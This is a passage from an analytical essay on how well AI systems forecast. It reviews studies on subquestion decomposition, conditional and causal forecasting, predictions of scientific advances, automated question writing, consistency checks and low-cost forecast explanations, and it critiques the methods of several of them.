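Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch came closer to testing explicit models. For each of 500 questions, they had a program write three to five subquestions. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro then answered the main question using that research and those forecasts. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. When they resampled the questions, the version with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of the resamples.

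They call the improvement significant, which slightly overstates it. Its cause is also unclear, because the version with subquestions got more research than the other, and got it two days later, when some events were closer to being settled. A fairer test would give both versions the same amount of research on the same day. The subquestions also didn't form a causal model, since nobody specified how their answers affected one another or the main question.

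A causal model has to handle conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

One remedy for misleading conditional forecasts, described in the previous section, is to ask about the common causes as well. According to the post, AI could do this on a much larger scale. A table with every combination of ten causes is too large for a person to fill in, but an AI system could do it for a modest fee. At least one company tries something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

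The institute plans to study causal forecasting in Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it forward many times, which shows both what usually follows the decision and what the decision causes. They could then test whether AI systems can tell the two apart, which they can't do with real elections because each happens only once. A forecaster that does well in Freeciv might still fail at real politics.

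### Scientific reasoning and scientific forecasting

A good causal model of AI has to get both the mechanisms and their speeds right. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested these two abilities separately, using 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. On advances made after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time when choosing which of four methods scientists had used, compared with 25% for guessing. When predicting whether a stated advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering No.

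The models also expected advances too late. The median error was between 4 and 26 months, depending on the model. Extra information from before the cutoff date helped, but large errors remained.

Both results need qualification. The date questions covered only advances that had happened, which makes even a good forecaster's dates look too late. Suppose she correctly gives each of 100 possible advances a 30% chance of arriving by March 2026, with a median date of 2028. About 30 arrive by then and only those enter the test, so her median is too late for every one. The yes-or-no questions have a related problem. One was whether researchers would show that a certain type of drug strengthens painkillers in mice without worsening their side effects. GPT-5.4 answered No because such an exact finding was unlikely to appear by the deadline. That reasoning would be sensible for a randomly chosen claim,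 but Wu and colleagues had taken this one from a published paper.

People did better than GPT-4o on questions about 100 advances in AI. On the yes-or-no questions, people scored 73% and GPT-4o scored 52.5%. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and the participants answered after many of the events had become public.

The finding that models are more informative about how AI will develop than about when fits the history of Bio Anchors, where an error in the rate of algorithmic progress moved the date by years. It also fits Astral Codex Ten's account of AI forecasts. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous math problems, that year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among a series of underestimates. Adjusting slightly from a base rate, which is usually the winning strategy, may work worse for AI than relying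 on a big idea such as scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more computation. Or the underestimates may all reflect one large mistake, like the benchmark forecasts in the 2022 tournament.

According to the institute's experts, if a developer tries to fix the problem by telling an AI forecaster to assume that progress will be fast, the forecaster raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply. If they are right, a language model can't reason with a world-model when it is given only the conclusion.

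### Writing questions in bulk

Testing a causal model takes many questions, and people write them slowly. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents with web access to draft 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other agents checked each draft for quality and ambiguity, and checked whether a program could find the answer. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained. Three copies of an AI agent later resolved them, and a different model decided when the three disagreed.

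An expert forecaster then checked 100 of the resolutions by hand and found that three questions should have been annulled and that the program had made four errors. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulling (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and that the program resolves 4.9% wrongly (1.6% to 9.8%). Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, which is within the interval for annulments, so the program may be no better than human authors, but it is much faster. Checking an answer by hand took 13 minutes on average, so checking the whole set would take about 325 hours.

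The questions covered topics such as regulation, markets and diplomacy, and all resolved within three months. Many were about whether a large institution would soon do what it had announced, and the answer was almost always No. A forecaster can do well on those by knowing that bureaucracies are slow. To forecast AI, developers would need questions tied to the links in a causal model, and nobody has shown that a program can choose such questions well.

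### Checking consistency without waiting

Some forecasting errors can be detected before any question resolves. Suppose a system gives 60% to an event and, when a tester rewords the question, 60% to the event not happening. Whichever happens, the squared errors will add up to 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.52. If the system had said 50% both times, they would add up to 0.50. The tester already knows that the system could have scored better, even if the question is about 2100.

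The same method works for more complex relations. The probability of AGI by 2030 can't exceed the probability of AGI by 2035, and the chance of a disaster must equal the average of its chances with and without a new law, weighted by how likely the law is to pass. A program can generate thousands of such checks. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says AI forecasters still sometimes misapply probability, so the checks would probably catch real mistakes.

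An explicit causal model with valid probabilities passes all of these checks automatically, because every answer comes from the same set of numbers. This is an advantage over asking a language model each question separately, but a consistent system can still be badly wrong, for example by putting every date ten years too late.

### Cheap explanations

If AI forecasters are about as accurate as superforecasters, they could also supply the public explanations that human forecasters rarely have time to write. In one demonstration, FutureSearch's system took five minutes and $8 of credits to estimate a 7% chance that Americans will get half as many respiratory infections by 2040, and it cited 212 sources. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10%. At $8 each, forecasts on the 700 AI safety questions from the earlier cost estimate would cost $5,600 instead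 of $3.5 million, although five minutes of machine research may not replace fifty hours of human work.

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already lets readers search the reasoning of three companies' AI systems and compare the systems' probabilities with those of experts and the Metaculus community.

The 7% forecast shows how such an explanation can help. Astral Codex Ten quotes its main points: the viruses are too varied, the project's schedule is tight, people may not bother with nasal sprays, and nobody measures colds well enough to confirm success. It adds that halving infections would be very hard "without transformative AI acceleration". A reader who expects such AI in the 2030s can see why she might disagree.

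The explanation doesn't show where the 7% came from, though. Four independent requirements with even odds would give about 6%, but the system didn't publish a probability for any of them. In a bot like Metaculus's, the model writes five explanations with five different numbers, and the bot combines the numbers. A developer may then recalibrate the result, so the published probability may not match any of the explanations.

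Even the explanation from a single run could be plausible without describing how the model reached its number. People also give such explanations, as the suspicions about Cotra's report illustrate, but a developer can test a program more easily than a person. She could add a false report that a vaccine against most cold viruses has passed its final trials, then run the forecast again. If the answer stays at 7%, the paragraph about viruses probably had little effect on the forecast.
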